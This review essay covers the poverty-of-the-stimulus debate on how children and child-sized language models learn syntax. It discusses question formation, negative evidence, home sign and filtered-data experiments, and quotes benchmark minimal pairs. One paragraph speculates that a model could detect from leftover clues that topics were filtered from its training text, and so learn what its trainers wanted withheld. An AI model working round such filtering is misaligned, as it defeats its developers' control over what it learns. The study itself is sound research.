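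Legate and Yang took 1.2% as the share of decisive sentences a child needs to settle a choice by age three. The decisive questions in Nina's recordings were 40 times rarer. Legate and Yang concluded that children cannot have learned the rule from these sentences and must know structure dependence innately.

The count is valuable, but the 1.2% benchmark is doubtful. Assuming a steady rate, a child hears between 0.8 and 8 million sentences by the age of the youngest children in the doll experiment. At 1.2%, at least 9,000 of them would be sentences like "There is a duck". A learner that gives both options a reasonable prior probability and gains even a hundredth of a bit of information from each example would have settled on one long before that age. It seems more likely that something else delays children, perhaps the difficulty of producing longer sentences. Legate and Yang replied to a similar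 objection that if 1.2% were more than enough, children would have learned the rule sooner, but this assumes that children use the rule as soon as they have the evidence for it.

The yardstick also treats every choice as equally hard. A child whose prior makes the first-auxiliary rule unlikely needs less evidence to reject it than a child who starts at even odds, and a general learning ability could in principle supply such a prior. But Legate and Yang rightly add that a learner without any prior would need to reject many other rules too.

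At one sentence in 3,700, a child would hear roughly 200 to 2,000 decisive questions by the same age. But some are less decisive than others. In "Where's the card that Maggie gave you for Halloween?" the relative clause has no visible auxiliary, so the first-auxiliary rule gives the right result unless the child assumes a hidden "did". Only eight of the 18 questions have a visible auxiliary in the relative clause. Legate and Yang doubt four of these because a child might take "what" in "What's that you're drawing?" to be the subject, in which case nothing has moved. Counting only the remaining four lowers the estimate to between 45 and 450. For yes/no questions alone, MacWhinney's search suggests two or three at most.

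Forty-five clear examples would be plenty for an ideal learner choosing between two rules, but a real toddler misses much of what people say to her and may hear "where's" as a single word. The claim that she lacks evidence therefore looks weak if she applies what she learns from "where" questions to yes/no questions, and strong if she doesn't. Yang and colleagues report a higher share of decisive sentences, 0.22%, perhaps because their texts include film subtitles and stories as well as speech to children.

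Pullum and Scholz's other cases show that how linguists describe a rule matters as much as how often children hear examples of it. In 1973 the linguist John Kimball argued that children know "It may have been raining" is grammatical although they almost never hear three auxiliaries in a row. Pullum and Scholz easily found examples in *Peter Pan* and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, and estimated that one sentence in 3,000 to 4,000 has this form. But they thought children would not need to hear any such sentences. A child can learn from short sentences that "may" can be followed by "have", "have" by "been", and "been" by "raining", and then combine these pairs. Kimball's puzzle arose because he assumed that children learn a single formula for the whole sequence.

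### Learning from the rest of the input

Simple sentences may also contain indirect evidence about complex questions. Reali and Christiansen (2005), in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, trained a very simple model on the speech of nine mothers to their one-year-olds. The model recorded how often each word followed each other word, and scored a new sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its word pairs. They tested it on pairs of questions such as "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" and "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?" The model gave the grammatical question the higher score in 96 of 100 cases, although the mothers had never asked a question of this kind.

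Kam and colleagues (2008) showed in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus* that the model preferred the right question mainly because "who is" and "that is" are common word pairs. Mothers say these pairs in sentences like "Who is that?" and "That is a ball", and English happens to use the same words to introduce relative clauses. The model did badly on questions where this coincidence didn't help, such as "Is the wagon that your sister is pushing red?" It also did badly on questions with "do" and on Dutch.

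In later experiments of this kind, researchers gave word-pair models some information about phrases. Putting brackets around noun phrases did not help, but when the researchers replaced each noun phrase with a single symbol, the model succeeded on all three types of question tested. This is close to what Chomsky would have predicted, since a learner that treats "the wagon that your sister is pushing" as one unit has only one auxiliary left to move. But it also means that an empiricist who can explain how children learn to recognize phrases has explained much of how they learn to ask questions.

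Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) tried to supply part of that explanation in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*. They asked whether a learner could discover from ordinary speech that sentences consist of phrases inside phrases. They took the speech addressed to Adam, the second child in Legate and Yang's count, and replaced each word with its category, so that "The man is happy" became "determiner, noun, auxiliary, adjective". After they removed ungrammatical sentences and some of the most complex ones, about 2,300 distinct patterns remained.

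Their model compared several types of grammar. One was just a list of every pattern in the data. Another, called a regular grammar, builds a sentence from left to right and chooses each category according to what came just before. A third, called a context-free or phrase-structure grammar, builds sentences out of phrases that can contain other phrases.

The model scored each grammar with Bayes' rule. The prior favoured short grammars. Like the size principle, the likelihood favoured grammars that made the actual sentences probable instead of spreading probability over sentences that never occurred. A good grammar therefore has to be reasonably short and fit the data reasonably well. A list of the sentences fits the data perfectly but is very long. A grammar that allows any sequence of categories is very short but makes every actual sentence improbable.

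When the data contained only the few most common patterns, simpler grammars scored best, because the patterns varied too little to justify the extra rules that phrases require. On the full set of patterns, a phrase-structure grammar scored best. This grammar could also handle a question like "Can eagles that are alive fly?", although the data contained no such question. It already needed a rule for noun phrases with relative clauses to handle statements, and a rule that puts an auxiliary before a noun phrase to handle simple questions. It could combine the two rules without further evidence.

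The researchers built a good deal into this learner. It could represent phrase-structure grammars from the start, and it was given the word categories. The researchers wrote the main candidate grammars by hand and used a computer search to improve them, so the model mostly chose among grammars instead of discovering them. It could also weigh all the data at once, which a child can't do. Perfors and colleagues accepted that a learner must be able to represent phrase structure before it can choose it. But they claimed that children need not be born preferring it, because the preference can come from a grammar's simplicity and its fit to the data.

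Berwick, Pietroski, Yankama and Chomsky (2011) replied in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* that the model had solved the wrong problem. A child can know that sentences have phrases without knowing that grammatical rules must refer to them. The child could recognize "eagles that fly" as a phrase and still believe that speakers form questions by moving the first auxiliary to the front.

They also objected that the model dealt only with which strings of words are allowed, while children have to learn what the strings mean. "Can eagles that fly eat?" means "Is it true that eagles that fly can eat?" and not "Is it true that eagles that can fly eat?", although the second question is also sensible. English speakers know that "can" goes with "eat", even though "fly" is closer to it. The winning grammar accepts the sentence but does not connect "can" with either verb, because it has separate rules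 for statements and questions and nothing that relates them.

Both objections are correct, and they limit what the model can show about the rule for questions. They matter less for the narrower result that a general preference for simplicity can lead a learner to phrase structure. Children also hear questions in situations where the meaning is often clear, and a learner that used this evidence might come to connect "can" with the right verb. Perfors and colleagues did not model this, so their work does not show whether it would happen.

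### Children who outdo their models

Nativists also have evidence from children whose language has more structure than anything around them. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and some grow up with no sign language and cannot make use of speech. Since the 1970s, the psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow has studied the gestures these children invent, which researchers call home sign.

Hearing parents gesture too, so the children might be copying them. Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander (1998) checked this by filming four deaf children in the United States and four in Taiwan, along with their mothers. The children combined gestures in a consistent order, for example by putting the gesture for an object before the gesture for what someone does to it. Their mothers mostly made one gesture at a time and did not follow this order. The American and Chinese children's gestures were more like each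 other's than like their own mothers'.

Dea Hunsicker and Goldin-Meadow (2012) later found something close to a phrase in the gestures of an American boy they call David. He sometimes pointed at a bird and then added his gesture for "bird". He used the pair in the same places in a sentence as a single gesture, which suggests that he treated it as a unit. Structure dependence requires units of this kind.

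Home sign remains limited, but in Nicaragua similar signing developed into a full language. Until the late 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of them together. The teachers taught spoken Spanish without much success, but the pupils began to sign among themselves. Each year younger children arrived and learned from the older ones.

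Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) compared 30 signers from three successive waves of pupils with ten hearing speakers of Spanish. Everyone retold a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a street. The Spanish speakers' gestures showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement. Signers from the first wave usually did the same, and used separate signs for "roll" and "descend" about a quarter of the time. Signers from the later waves used separate signs about three-quarters of the time. The single movement arguably depicts the event better, since the cat rolls and descends at once, but the younger children still broke it into parts that they could reuse in other sentences.

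This is strong evidence that children bring a bias to learning, because the input did not contain the structure they produced. Dupre counts a trait as innate to the extent that the learner's surroundings do not explain its structure. By this standard, much of home sign is innate. The evidence that the bias is specific to language is weaker. People also divide events into parts when they plan or remember them. A child with this general habit and a strong wish to be understood might invent reusable signs and put them in a consistent order. Most home sign sentences are too short to show whether they obey odder restrictions, such as the one that rules out "What will Selim sell his car and?"

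The Nicaraguan case also shows that the bias alone does not produce a full language. Deaf people who remain isolated keep using home sign as adults and do not develop a language as rich. The full language required a community and several waves of young learners, each of which changed what it received. This resembles Kirby's account of how languages come to suit children, although the change was much faster than one might have guessed.

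Children probably favour rules about phrases over rules about word positions after hearing at most a few hundred clear examples. The evidence from children does not show whether this preference is specific to language, or whether three-year-olds were born with it or had already learned it. To find out, researchers would have to hide every relative clause from some children for years, or raise children with different innate biases. They can only run such experiments on artificial learners.

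## Can a learner learn from what it never hears?

English speakers say both "give a book to the library" and "give the library a book". They also say "donate a book to the library", but most find "donate the library a book" odd. A child who has heard "give", "send" and "lend" in both patterns has good reason to use both with "donate", and no sentence she hears will show that she is wrong. C. L. Baker described this problem in 1979, and linguists call it Baker's paradox.

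The child can't just reject everything she hasn't heard. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (Leong and Linzen, 2024) compares the verbs "last" and "defenestrate" (to throw out of a window). Most English speakers have never heard "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" or "One hour was lasted by the meeting", but they accept the first and reject the second. An inborn rule can't fully explain this, because languages differ in which verbs they allow in the passive. In Kinyarwanda, for example, the equivalent of "Two buttons are had by the shirt" is an ordinary sentence.

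Children do go too far at first, and say things like "Mom laughed the baby". Later they stop.

### Do parents correct them?

Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon looked for evidence of the simplest explanation, that parents point out the mistakes, in recordings of three American children. They reported in 1970 that parents approved or disapproved mostly according to whether a remark was true. When Eve said of her mother, "He a girl", her mother answered, "That's right." Sarah's sentence "There's the animal farmhouse" was grammatical, but her mother corrected her because the building was a lighthouse.

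Later studies found that some parents give subtler feedback by repeating or rephrasing faulty sentences a little more often than good ones. Gary Marcus argued in 1993 that this feedback is too weak to help. He calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word more than 85 times to be reasonably sure from the replies that it was ungrammatical. The number is high because each reply gives little information. If a parent rephrases 20% of faulty sentences and 12% of good ones, a reply provides about 0.04 bits on average, and the child needs more than 100 replies to reach odds of 20 to 1.

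Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark (2003) were more optimistic. In their study of five children aged two to four, parents reformulated faulty sentences significantly more often than they repeated correct ones, and the children often took up the new form or acknowledged it. To reach his figure, Marcus also assumed that a child judges each sentence separately, but a child could combine the replies to many sentences with the same mistake. Parents' replies probably help with common errors, but they can't help with errors that children hardly ever make, such as "Is the man who tall is happy?" Yang and colleagues also note that parents don't tell children that they can't ask "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"

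### What Gold proved

People often cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem as proof that children need either correction or innate knowledge. Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. A learner receives only sentences from one language, in any order and with any repetitions, and every sentence of the language appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes its guess again. It has to succeed for every language in a given family, whatever order the sentences come in.

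Suppose the family contains an endless chain of languages, each including everything in the one before it and more, and also the language that combines them all. Gold's theorem implies that no learner can succeed on the whole family.

Suppose the first language allows up to one "very" before "good", the second up to two, and so on, and one further language allows any number. If a learner can identify every limited language in the chain, we can present the unlimited one in a way that keeps the learner from ever identifying it. We present the first language until the learner guesses it, then add sentences from the second until it guesses that, and continue up the chain. Over the whole sequence the learner hears every sentence of the unlimited language, but it never stops changing its guess. The regular and phrase-structure grammars that Perfors and colleagues compared both generate families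 of languages with such chains.

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, describes how rationalists argue from this kind of problem to innateness. They say that whatever keeps the child from settling on too large a language is most plausibly specific to language and unlearned. Gold's theorem supports at most the claim that the child's guesses need a limit, because nothing in it concerns where that limit would come from.

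It also assumes that the sentences may come in an order designed to mislead the learner. Parents don't try to mislead their children, and the frequencies of their sentences carry information. Suppose speakers of the unlimited language add each further "very" with probability one half. One sentence in 16 would then contain four or more. A learner that began by treating a limit of three and no limit as equally likely, then heard 100 sentences with no more than three in any of them, should favour the limit by over 600 to 1.

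James Horning proved in 1969 that a learner that uses frequencies in this way can, with probability 1, identify grammars in a broad family of probabilistic phrase-structure grammars from positive examples alone. But Dana Angluin showed in 1988 that frequencies help only a learner that can assume something about how they arise. If the frequencies can follow any pattern, Gold's obstacle returns.

### The arithmetic of absence

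The same reasoning works for a single verb. Suppose a verb that allows the "give the library a book" pattern would appear in it in 20% of its uses. The chance of 20 uses without the pattern would then be 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, compared with 100% if the verb forbids the pattern. If a learner starts at even odds, 20 such uses bring the odds that the verb forbids the pattern to about 87 to 1. If an allowed pattern would appear in only 1% of uses, the odds after 20 uses are about 1.2 to 1, and the learner needs about 440 uses to reach 87 to 1. In general, if an allowed form would appear in each use with probability p, n uses without it give a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p)^n in favor of the form being forbidden.

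This removes much of the paradox about "last" and "defenestrate". Leong and Linzen cite a figure that about one English utterance in ten is passive. In their 100 million words of web text, "last" appeared 723 times in active sentences with an object, so at that rate it should also have appeared in about 80 passives. Their software found four, some of which were errors in its analysis. Someone who has met "defenestrate" three times, always in the active, has odds of only about 1.4 to 1 against the verb having a passive, and should go on assuming that it behaves like most others.

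To use this arithmetic, a learner has to know how often an allowed form would appear. For a new verb, she can only estimate this from other verbs, much as someone who has drawn marbles from several bags can guess what a new bag holds. In 2010 Perfors and two colleagues trained a model that makes this kind of estimate on a sample of speech to children, and it learned which verbs take both "give" patterns ("give him the book" and "give the book to him").

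She also has to know how the examples were chosen. When people talk, they choose among the sentences their grammar allows, so if they never use a form, their grammar probably doesn't allow it. Psychologists call this strong sampling, and the size principle depends on it. Suppose instead that someone who doesn't know the language writes a list of word strings, and a native speaker marks each as good or bad. If "donate the library a book" isn't on the list, the student learns only that the writer didn't think of it. This is weak sampling, in which someone collects examples without regard to the rule and then labels them.

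Anne Hsu and Thomas Griffiths (2009) taught adults a small artificial language in which one verb never appeared in a certain pattern, and tested whether the way they presented the task changed how people interpreted the gap. When the sentences seemed to come from speakers of the language, people tended to take the gap as a sign that the pattern was wrong for that verb. When the task was to learn which sentences were grammatical from labelled examples, people were more willing to accept the verb in that pattern.

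A child's situation is closer to strong sampling, but parents also choose their topics to suit her. If they never talk about donating, she has no uses of "donate" to count, and she can't infer anything about its grammar from the word's absence.

### Which silences count?

Linguists disagree about which sentences a child treats as evidence against a form the child never hears. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) explains the two main proposals with the verb "laugh". On the entrenchment account, every ordinary use of the verb counts against "she laughed me", including "he laughed" and "she laughed at me". On the statistical pre-emption account, which the linguist Adele Goldberg developed, only a rival form with nearly the same meaning counts, such as "she made me laugh".

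Pre-emption seems to provide enough evidence, at least for a learner who understands what speakers mean. Someone who says "the baby laughed" would not have said "Mom laughed the baby" even if English allowed it, so her sentence is hardly evidence against the second form. Someone who says "Mom made the baby laugh" has passed up a chance to use that shorter form. If speakers would use it half the time when English allowed it, each such sentence provides one bit of evidence against it. In 26 million words of recorded conversation between children and their carers, Wang and colleagues counted 99 sentences of this type with "laugh" and 15 with "smile". Even 15 bits amount to odds of about 33,000 to 1, although the counts include sentences with other verbs, such as "let", which do not always mean the same thing.

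Experiments on people also favour pre-emption. Samara and colleagues (2023), in *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment*, ran five studies in which children and adults learned artificial languages. The only evidence that a combination of words was wrong came from rival forms with a similar meaning for some participants, and from forms with a different meaning for others. In all five studies, the first group came to rate the missing combinations as less acceptable, while the second group showed no such effect. These languages were tiny and people learned them quickly, so entrenchment might still matter over years of exposure.

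The two accounts are hard to separate with real verbs, because a sentence like "she made me laugh" counts as evidence under both. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to separate them in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, using human judgments of 80 verbs like "give" and "donate". The strength of a verb's preference for one pattern predicted the judgments fairly well, with a correlation of 0.58 after they controlled for the verb's total frequency. Total frequency predicted almost nothing once they controlled for that preference. But a verb that keeps to one pattern is by definition rare in the other, so the preference measure may partly reflect how often people have heard the form they are judging.

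### Counting verbs or counting bits

Charles Yang, who counted children's questions with Legate, thinks that children don't work out expected frequencies. According to his Tolerance Principle, a child adopts a rule for N words if at most N / ln N of them are exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. This allows about 21 exceptions for 100 verbs and about four for ten. Yang derives the threshold by assuming that speakers run through their memorized exceptions before they apply a rule, and that children adopt the rule if this process takes less time on average than searching a list of all the words.

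A verb that a child has not yet heard in a pattern counts like an exception. Suppose she knows 50 verbs of giving and telling, and has heard 40 of them in the "give the library a book" pattern. The ten missing verbs are below the threshold of 12, so she extends the pattern to all 50 and may well say "donate the library a book". If she then learns 20 more verbs and hears none of them in the pattern, 30 out of 70 are missing and the threshold is only 16, so she gives up the general rule and looks for narrower ones. She can correct her error this way without estimating how often she should have heard "donate" in the pattern. The principle makes unusually exact predictions, but they depend on which verbs the child groups together. It also treats hearing "last" a thousand times without a passive the same as hearing it once.

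Hsu and Chater (2010) asked how much speech an ideal learner would need. Their learner seeks the shortest combined description of its grammar and the sentences it has heard. Adding "except donate" lengthens the grammar, but it shortens the description of each use of the verb, because the grammar no longer assigns probability to a form that never occurs. If the exception adds 30 bits to the grammar and the missing form would have taken up 20% of uses, the exception shortens the total description after about 93 uses. At 1%, it takes about 2,070.

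Hsu and Chater applied this method to a range of standard puzzles about language learning. Some restrictions were easy to learn from ordinary speech, while others seemed to require further cues or innate constraints. So even an ideal learner can't infer every restriction from never hearing it broken in the time a child has, and the nativist's case has to rest on the restrictions that are hard to learn this way.

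### The trouble with "one"

The word "one" became a test case for whether children can learn from what they never hear. In "Jack has a yellow bottle and Lily has another one", the word seems to stand for "yellow bottle". Linguists traditionally held that "one" replaces a phrase, never a bare noun, and Baker argued in 1978 that children could not learn this from the speech they hear.

Jeffrey Lidz, Sandra Waxman and Jennifer Freedman (2003) tested infants aged 18 months. Each infant saw a yellow bottle and heard a voice call it "a yellow bottle". Then a yellow bottle and a blue one appeared side by side. Infants who heard "Do you see another one?" looked longer at the yellow bottle, and infants who heard a neutral question looked longer at the blue one. In recordings of speech to children, only about 1 in 400 uses of "one" made clear what the word stood for. The researchers concluded that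 the infants knew something about "one" that they couldn't have learned from the speech they heard.

Terry Regier and Susanne Gahl (2004) replied that the infants could have learned it from what adults didn't say. If "one" could mean just "bottle", adults who had mentioned a yellow bottle would sometimes call a blue one "another one". Suppose bottles come in four equally common colours, and "another one" always refers to a yellow bottle. Each case then provides 2 bits of evidence that "one" means "yellow bottle", and five cases favour that reading by about 1,000 to 1. Regier and Gahl's Bayesian learner needed only a little data to reach the traditional rule.

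But Pearl and Lidz (2009) found that such a learner succeeds only if it ignores most of what parents say. Parents usually leave out the adjective, as in "Look, a bottle! There's another one." Both hypotheses fit this sentence, but the size principle favours the bare-noun hypothesis because it covers fewer expressions. A learner that used all the data therefore ended up with the wrong rule. Pearl and Benjamin Mis (2016) avoided this problem with a learner that also used other pronouns, such as "it", and could then reproduce the infants' choices.

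Other linguists questioned the rule itself. Part of the traditional evidence for it was the claim that speakers can't say "this student of physics and that one of chemistry", where "one" replaces only "student". John Payne, Pullum, Scholz and Eva Berlage (2013) collected sentences of this kind from real texts and concluded that English has no such rule. If they are right, there is no rule for innate knowledge to explain. The infants may have assumed, as most people would, that "another one" means another thing like the last.

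### Removing sentences from a model's text

Leong and Linzen tested whether language models learn that a verb sounds wrong in the passive because its passives are missing from the training text. They trained small models on 100 million words and measured how much lower the models scored each verb in the passive than in the active. Across verbs, these differences correlated at about 0.9 with ratings from people. The researchers then took verbs that passivize easily and removed most of their passives from the text. For "drop", they kept 18 of 1,146 passives to match the ratio of actives to passives for "last". Models trained on the altered text scored "The cup was dropped by a boy" lower than the original models did, but still much higher than a passive with "last", so the original models must have used other evidence besides how often each verb appeared in the passive.

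Removing passives takes away evidence for the form without adding evidence against it. In a further experiment, Leong and Linzen invented a verb and added up to 2,000 sentences that used it only in the active. The gap in probability between its active and its passive widened as the models saw more of these sentences, as it should if models learn from absence. But sentences with the new verb also became more probable in general as the verb grew familiar. The gap may have widened because the active gained more than the passive, without the models learning to treat the passive as wrong.

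This experiment also tested an older idea, that verbs passivize more easily when the action changes its object, as in robbing a shop but not bordering a park. The effect was small and in the opposite direction, but Leong and Linzen count it as support for the idea.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem with the gap by measuring only the probability of the bad sentence. They trained some models without the "made me laugh" sentences and others without an equal number of other sentences containing "laugh". If pre-emption works, the first group should give "Tommy laughed me" a higher probability than the second. For most of the six verbs they tested, the first group gave the bad sentence a lower probability. Training on "made me laugh" had apparently made "laughed me" more probable, probably because verbs like "boil" allow both patterns. Weak signs of pre-emption appeared only when the researchers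 removed such sentences for all verbs at once.

Guo and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion after giving a trained model extra text. When they tripled the frequency of a verb's usual pattern, the gap in probability between the usual and the unusual pattern widened. Wang and colleagues object that the gap would widen even if only the usual sentence had become more probable. Their objection seems right, and it leaves little evidence that seeing a rival form teaches small models to reject a missing one. To learn this, the models may need more information about what speakers meant, which children can often get from the situation.

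### Gaps that somebody made

Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, removed two patterns, "give something to someone" and "give someone something", from a model's training text. English speakers like to put the shorter phrase first, so they prefer "give it to the boy who signed up for class" to "give the boy who signed up for class it". A model trained on 88 million words of ordinary text had the same preference, with a correlation of −0.43 between relative length and choice of pattern. A model that had seen almost no examples of either pattern still had a correlation of −0.24. When the researchers also reordered the remaining sentences to put long phrases first, the preference disappeared, which shows that the model had learned it from other kinds of sentences. Yao and colleagues did not test whether the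 models would reject "donate the library a book".

The filter also missed some sentences. The researchers checked 4,000 sentences that it had let through and found one it should have removed. At that rate, about 2,250 would remain among nine million, so they added the same number of sentences with the opposite order to cancel them out.

None of these experiments tested whether a model could notice that someone had filtered its text, so what follows is inference from the arithmetic. Suppose someone removes every mention of chess from a library and trains a model on the rest. If one document in a thousand would normally mention chess, a million documents without it practically rule out a world in which people play chess and the library is a fair sample. Chess might not exist, or someone might have removed every mention of it. Both explanations predict the absence perfectly, so the absence provides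 zero bits for choosing between them, and the model's conclusion depends on its prior. A model that assumes its text is a fair sample will conclude that chess doesn't exist.

In practice the model probably wouldn't get that far, because it would have no idea of chess. It would need a reason to expect the game, which could come only from what the filter had left behind, such as a novel in which someone sacrifices a bishop to save a queen. The chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted the element later named gallium from an empty place in his periodic table, but only because the known elements around it formed a clear pattern. A filter that removed chess but left a detailed history of board games might therefore reveal more than one that removed all board games. If a model did conclude that someone had removed a subject, it would also learn what that person didn't want it to know.

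## Do language models trained on child-sized input learn what children learn?

Neural networks can help test the poverty of the stimulus argument because researchers control both their training data and their starting state. A language model starts with random weights (the numbers that determine its output), and training adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in the text. Nothing in its design refers to auxiliaries, subjects or clauses. If such a model learned to form questions as children do, from the amount of language a child receives, this would show that a learner can do so without an inborn grammar, though children might still have one.

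A failure would be harder to interpret. A network without built-in grammar still has an inductive bias, and *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that this bias dominates the result when the data are as limited as a child's. The bias comes from the architecture, starting weights and training procedure, and nobody chose these to resemble a child. So a network may fail because the input contains too little information for any learner without built-in grammar, or because this network uses the input badly.

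Small models can't answer questions about grammar, so researchers test them with minimal pairs. A minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in one feature, such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and "Did the man who read the book will leave?" The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the sentence, which some tests adjust for length. The model passes if the grammatical sentence scores higher, so a model that guesses gets 50%.

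Comparing the two sentences in a minimal pair is useful because a sentence's probability depends mostly on what it is about, and both sentences are about the same thing. But people can judge a sentence on its own. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) discusses the objection that minimal pairs therefore hold models to a lower standard than people.

### Questions and islands

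Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network, LSTMs and transformers, on 9.6 million words of transcribed conversation with children. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer, the design behind today's large models, can look back at any earlier word directly. The researchers also taught the networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the first-auxiliary and the main-auxiliary rule. When a statement had a relative clause in its subject, both kinds of network behaved more as if they had learned the first-auxiliary rule, which children almost never follow.

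Later studies improved on this by training for longer, using text with more complex sentences, or having the network predict every word instead of only converting statements. Yang and colleagues (2026) note that most of these studies used artificial data. Yedetore and Najoung Kim (2024) found that transformers favoured the right rule more when they learned the meanings of sentences as well as their words.

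The linguist John Ross gave the name "islands" to phrases that a question word cannot move out of. "What did Ruth, who helped the girl, like?" is a normal question, but "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" is not, because "what" would have to come from inside the relative clause. Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy (2024) tested whether networks' predictions reflect this restriction. After "I know what", a reader expects a noun to be missing later in the sentence, and this expectation should weaken inside an island. The tested networks also predicted a missing noun less strongly there. The researchers concluded that the argument from the poverty of the stimulus fails for this part of grammar.

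Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir (2024) replied that the networks had learned only an approximation, and tested two constructions where the approximation fails. In "Which letter did you burn without reading?", something is missing after "burn" and again after "reading". The second gap is inside an island, but the first makes it acceptable, so linguists call it a parasitic gap. The sentence is unacceptable without the first gap, as in "Which letter did you burn the envelope without reading?" The other construction is across-the-board movement. English speakers can't ask "What will Selim sell his car and?", but they can ask "What will Selim sell and Maria buy?", where both halves have a gap. The question is unacceptable if only one half has a gap, as in "What will Selim sell and Maria buy his bike?"

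Networks trained on child-sized text did barely better than chance on these constructions. One improved considerably when Lan and colleagues added artificial examples to its training text. They took this as tentative evidence that the network could learn the pattern and that ordinary text contains too few examples of it.

This seems true of that network, but a different learner might need fewer examples. It is also unclear how early children master parasitic gaps. An adult who accepts the sentence about the letter has heard far more than 10 million words.

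### Taking sentences away

Lan and colleagues added sentences to a network's training text, while Abhinav Patil and colleagues (2024) removed some to find out how much networks learn from indirect evidence. For example, they took out sentences in which a prepositional phrase follows the subject, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here", and then tested whether the network still chose "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They repeated this for many constructions. Both LSTMs and transformers did surprisingly well on the sentence types missing from their training text.

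Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) studied a much rarer pattern, "a beautiful five days", which is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They removed every example from about 100 million words of text and trained models on the rest. The models still gave the pattern more probability than altered versions such as "a five beautiful days". When the researchers also removed related phrases like "a few days", the models learned the pattern less well, so the preference came at least partly from more common phrases in which "a" goes with a plural. Similarly, Yao and colleagues' models learned from sentences without "give" to put short phrases first.

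These results suggest that counting only decisive sentences underestimates the evidence. But "a few days" resembles "a beautiful five days" much more closely than the simple questions children hear resemble questions with a clause in the subject.

### PoSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues built their test set, PoSH-Bench, because earlier studies had used different text and different tests for each construction. It has 4,500 minimal pairs covering four phenomena that nativists have often cited:

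- Questions with a relative clause in the subject, like the pair about the man and the book.
- Islands, including the relative clause in the question about Ruth.
- Binding, which governs words like "herself". "The boy said the girl likes herself" is fine, but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not, because the word has to refer to someone in its own clause.
- The short form "wanna". Speakers can shorten "Who do you want to kiss?" but not "Who do you want to laugh?", where "who" is the person laughing.

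The researchers assembled training texts of 10, 30 and 50 million words, to match the range of estimates of how many words a five-year-old has heard, and one of 100 million words for an older child. About three-quarters of the words in the three smaller texts come from transcribed speech and subtitles, and the rest from simple writing such as children's stories.

The researchers prepared two versions of each smaller text, one with direct positive evidence for questions and binding at its natural rate and one with none. The other two phenomena had no direct examples to remove. They designed the filter to remove too much rather than too little, and it removed about 0.2% of sentences for questions and 0.07% for binding. They then checked 1,000 of the remaining sentences for each phenomenon and found no decisive questions, but six sentences from which a model could still have learned binding.

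The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right. The five-word model is a statistical baseline that predicts each word from the four before it.

| | Transformer, 10 million words, no direct examples | Transformer, 50 million words, no direct examples | Transformer, 100 million words, nothing removed | Five-word model, 10 million words, no direct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68 | 72 | 82 | 58 |
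| Questions | 56 | 54 | 52 | 61 |
| Binding | 53 | 65 | 73 | 45 |
| "Wanna" | 78 | 85 | 92 | 77 |

With 10 million words and no direct examples, the transformers beat chance on all four phenomena. Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks can extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they sound. A model that reliably chose correctly on one question pair in nine and chose at random on the others would get 56%. The five-word model, which does not represent clauses, did better than that on questions and about equally well on "wanna". Short sequences of words are evidently enough to solve some of these pairs, as Kam and colleagues found for the earlier word-pair model.

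The evidence is stronger for islands and binding, where the transformers clearly beat the five-word model and improved with more text. But their accuracy varied widely within these categories. After training on 10 million words, they got 94% on pairs like "What did the girl see that he likes?" and "What did the girl see whether he likes?", perhaps only because "see that" is more common than "see whether". They got 37% on relative clauses like the one about Ruth, which is worse than guessing, and only 65% after training on 100 million words.

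Questions are the most revealing case because neither more text nor direct examples helped. The 10-million-word text has about 1.4 million sentences, so the version with direct examples contained roughly 3,000 such examples, more than the few hundred to two thousand a child might hear by the age at which children avoid the first-auxiliary error. The filter was loose, so some of the 3,000 were probably not decisive. Still, transformers trained on this version scored 55%, compared with 56% without the examples, so a lack of decisive sentences can't explain their low scores.

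The type of text also mattered less than one might expect. Transformers trained on Wikipedia got about 60% on questions, slightly more than those trained on child-oriented text, although Yang and colleagues' statistical analysis favours child-oriented text here. The Wikipedia models did much worse on "wanna", a word that encyclopedias hardly ever use.

Yang and colleagues then tried to give the transformer trained on 10 million words a better bias in three ways. The first was to train it on strings of nested brackets before any English, to bias it toward phrases inside phrases. The second was to guide its attention using the grammatical structure of each sentence, which a separate program supplied. The third was to focus its attention on the most recent words at first, then gradually extend it to earlier ones. This third method follows the psychologist Elissa Newport's proposal that children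 learn language well partly because they can't hold much in memory.

The second bias gave the best results on three broad tests of English grammar, followed by the third. On PoSH-Bench, the biases helped less, and less consistently. Steering attention helped with questions and binding but not with islands, while brackets combined with the widening view helped with islands. Even a network with a grammatical analysis of every sentence it read did not master all four phenomena. Yang and colleagues caution that other ways of building in the same biases might work better.

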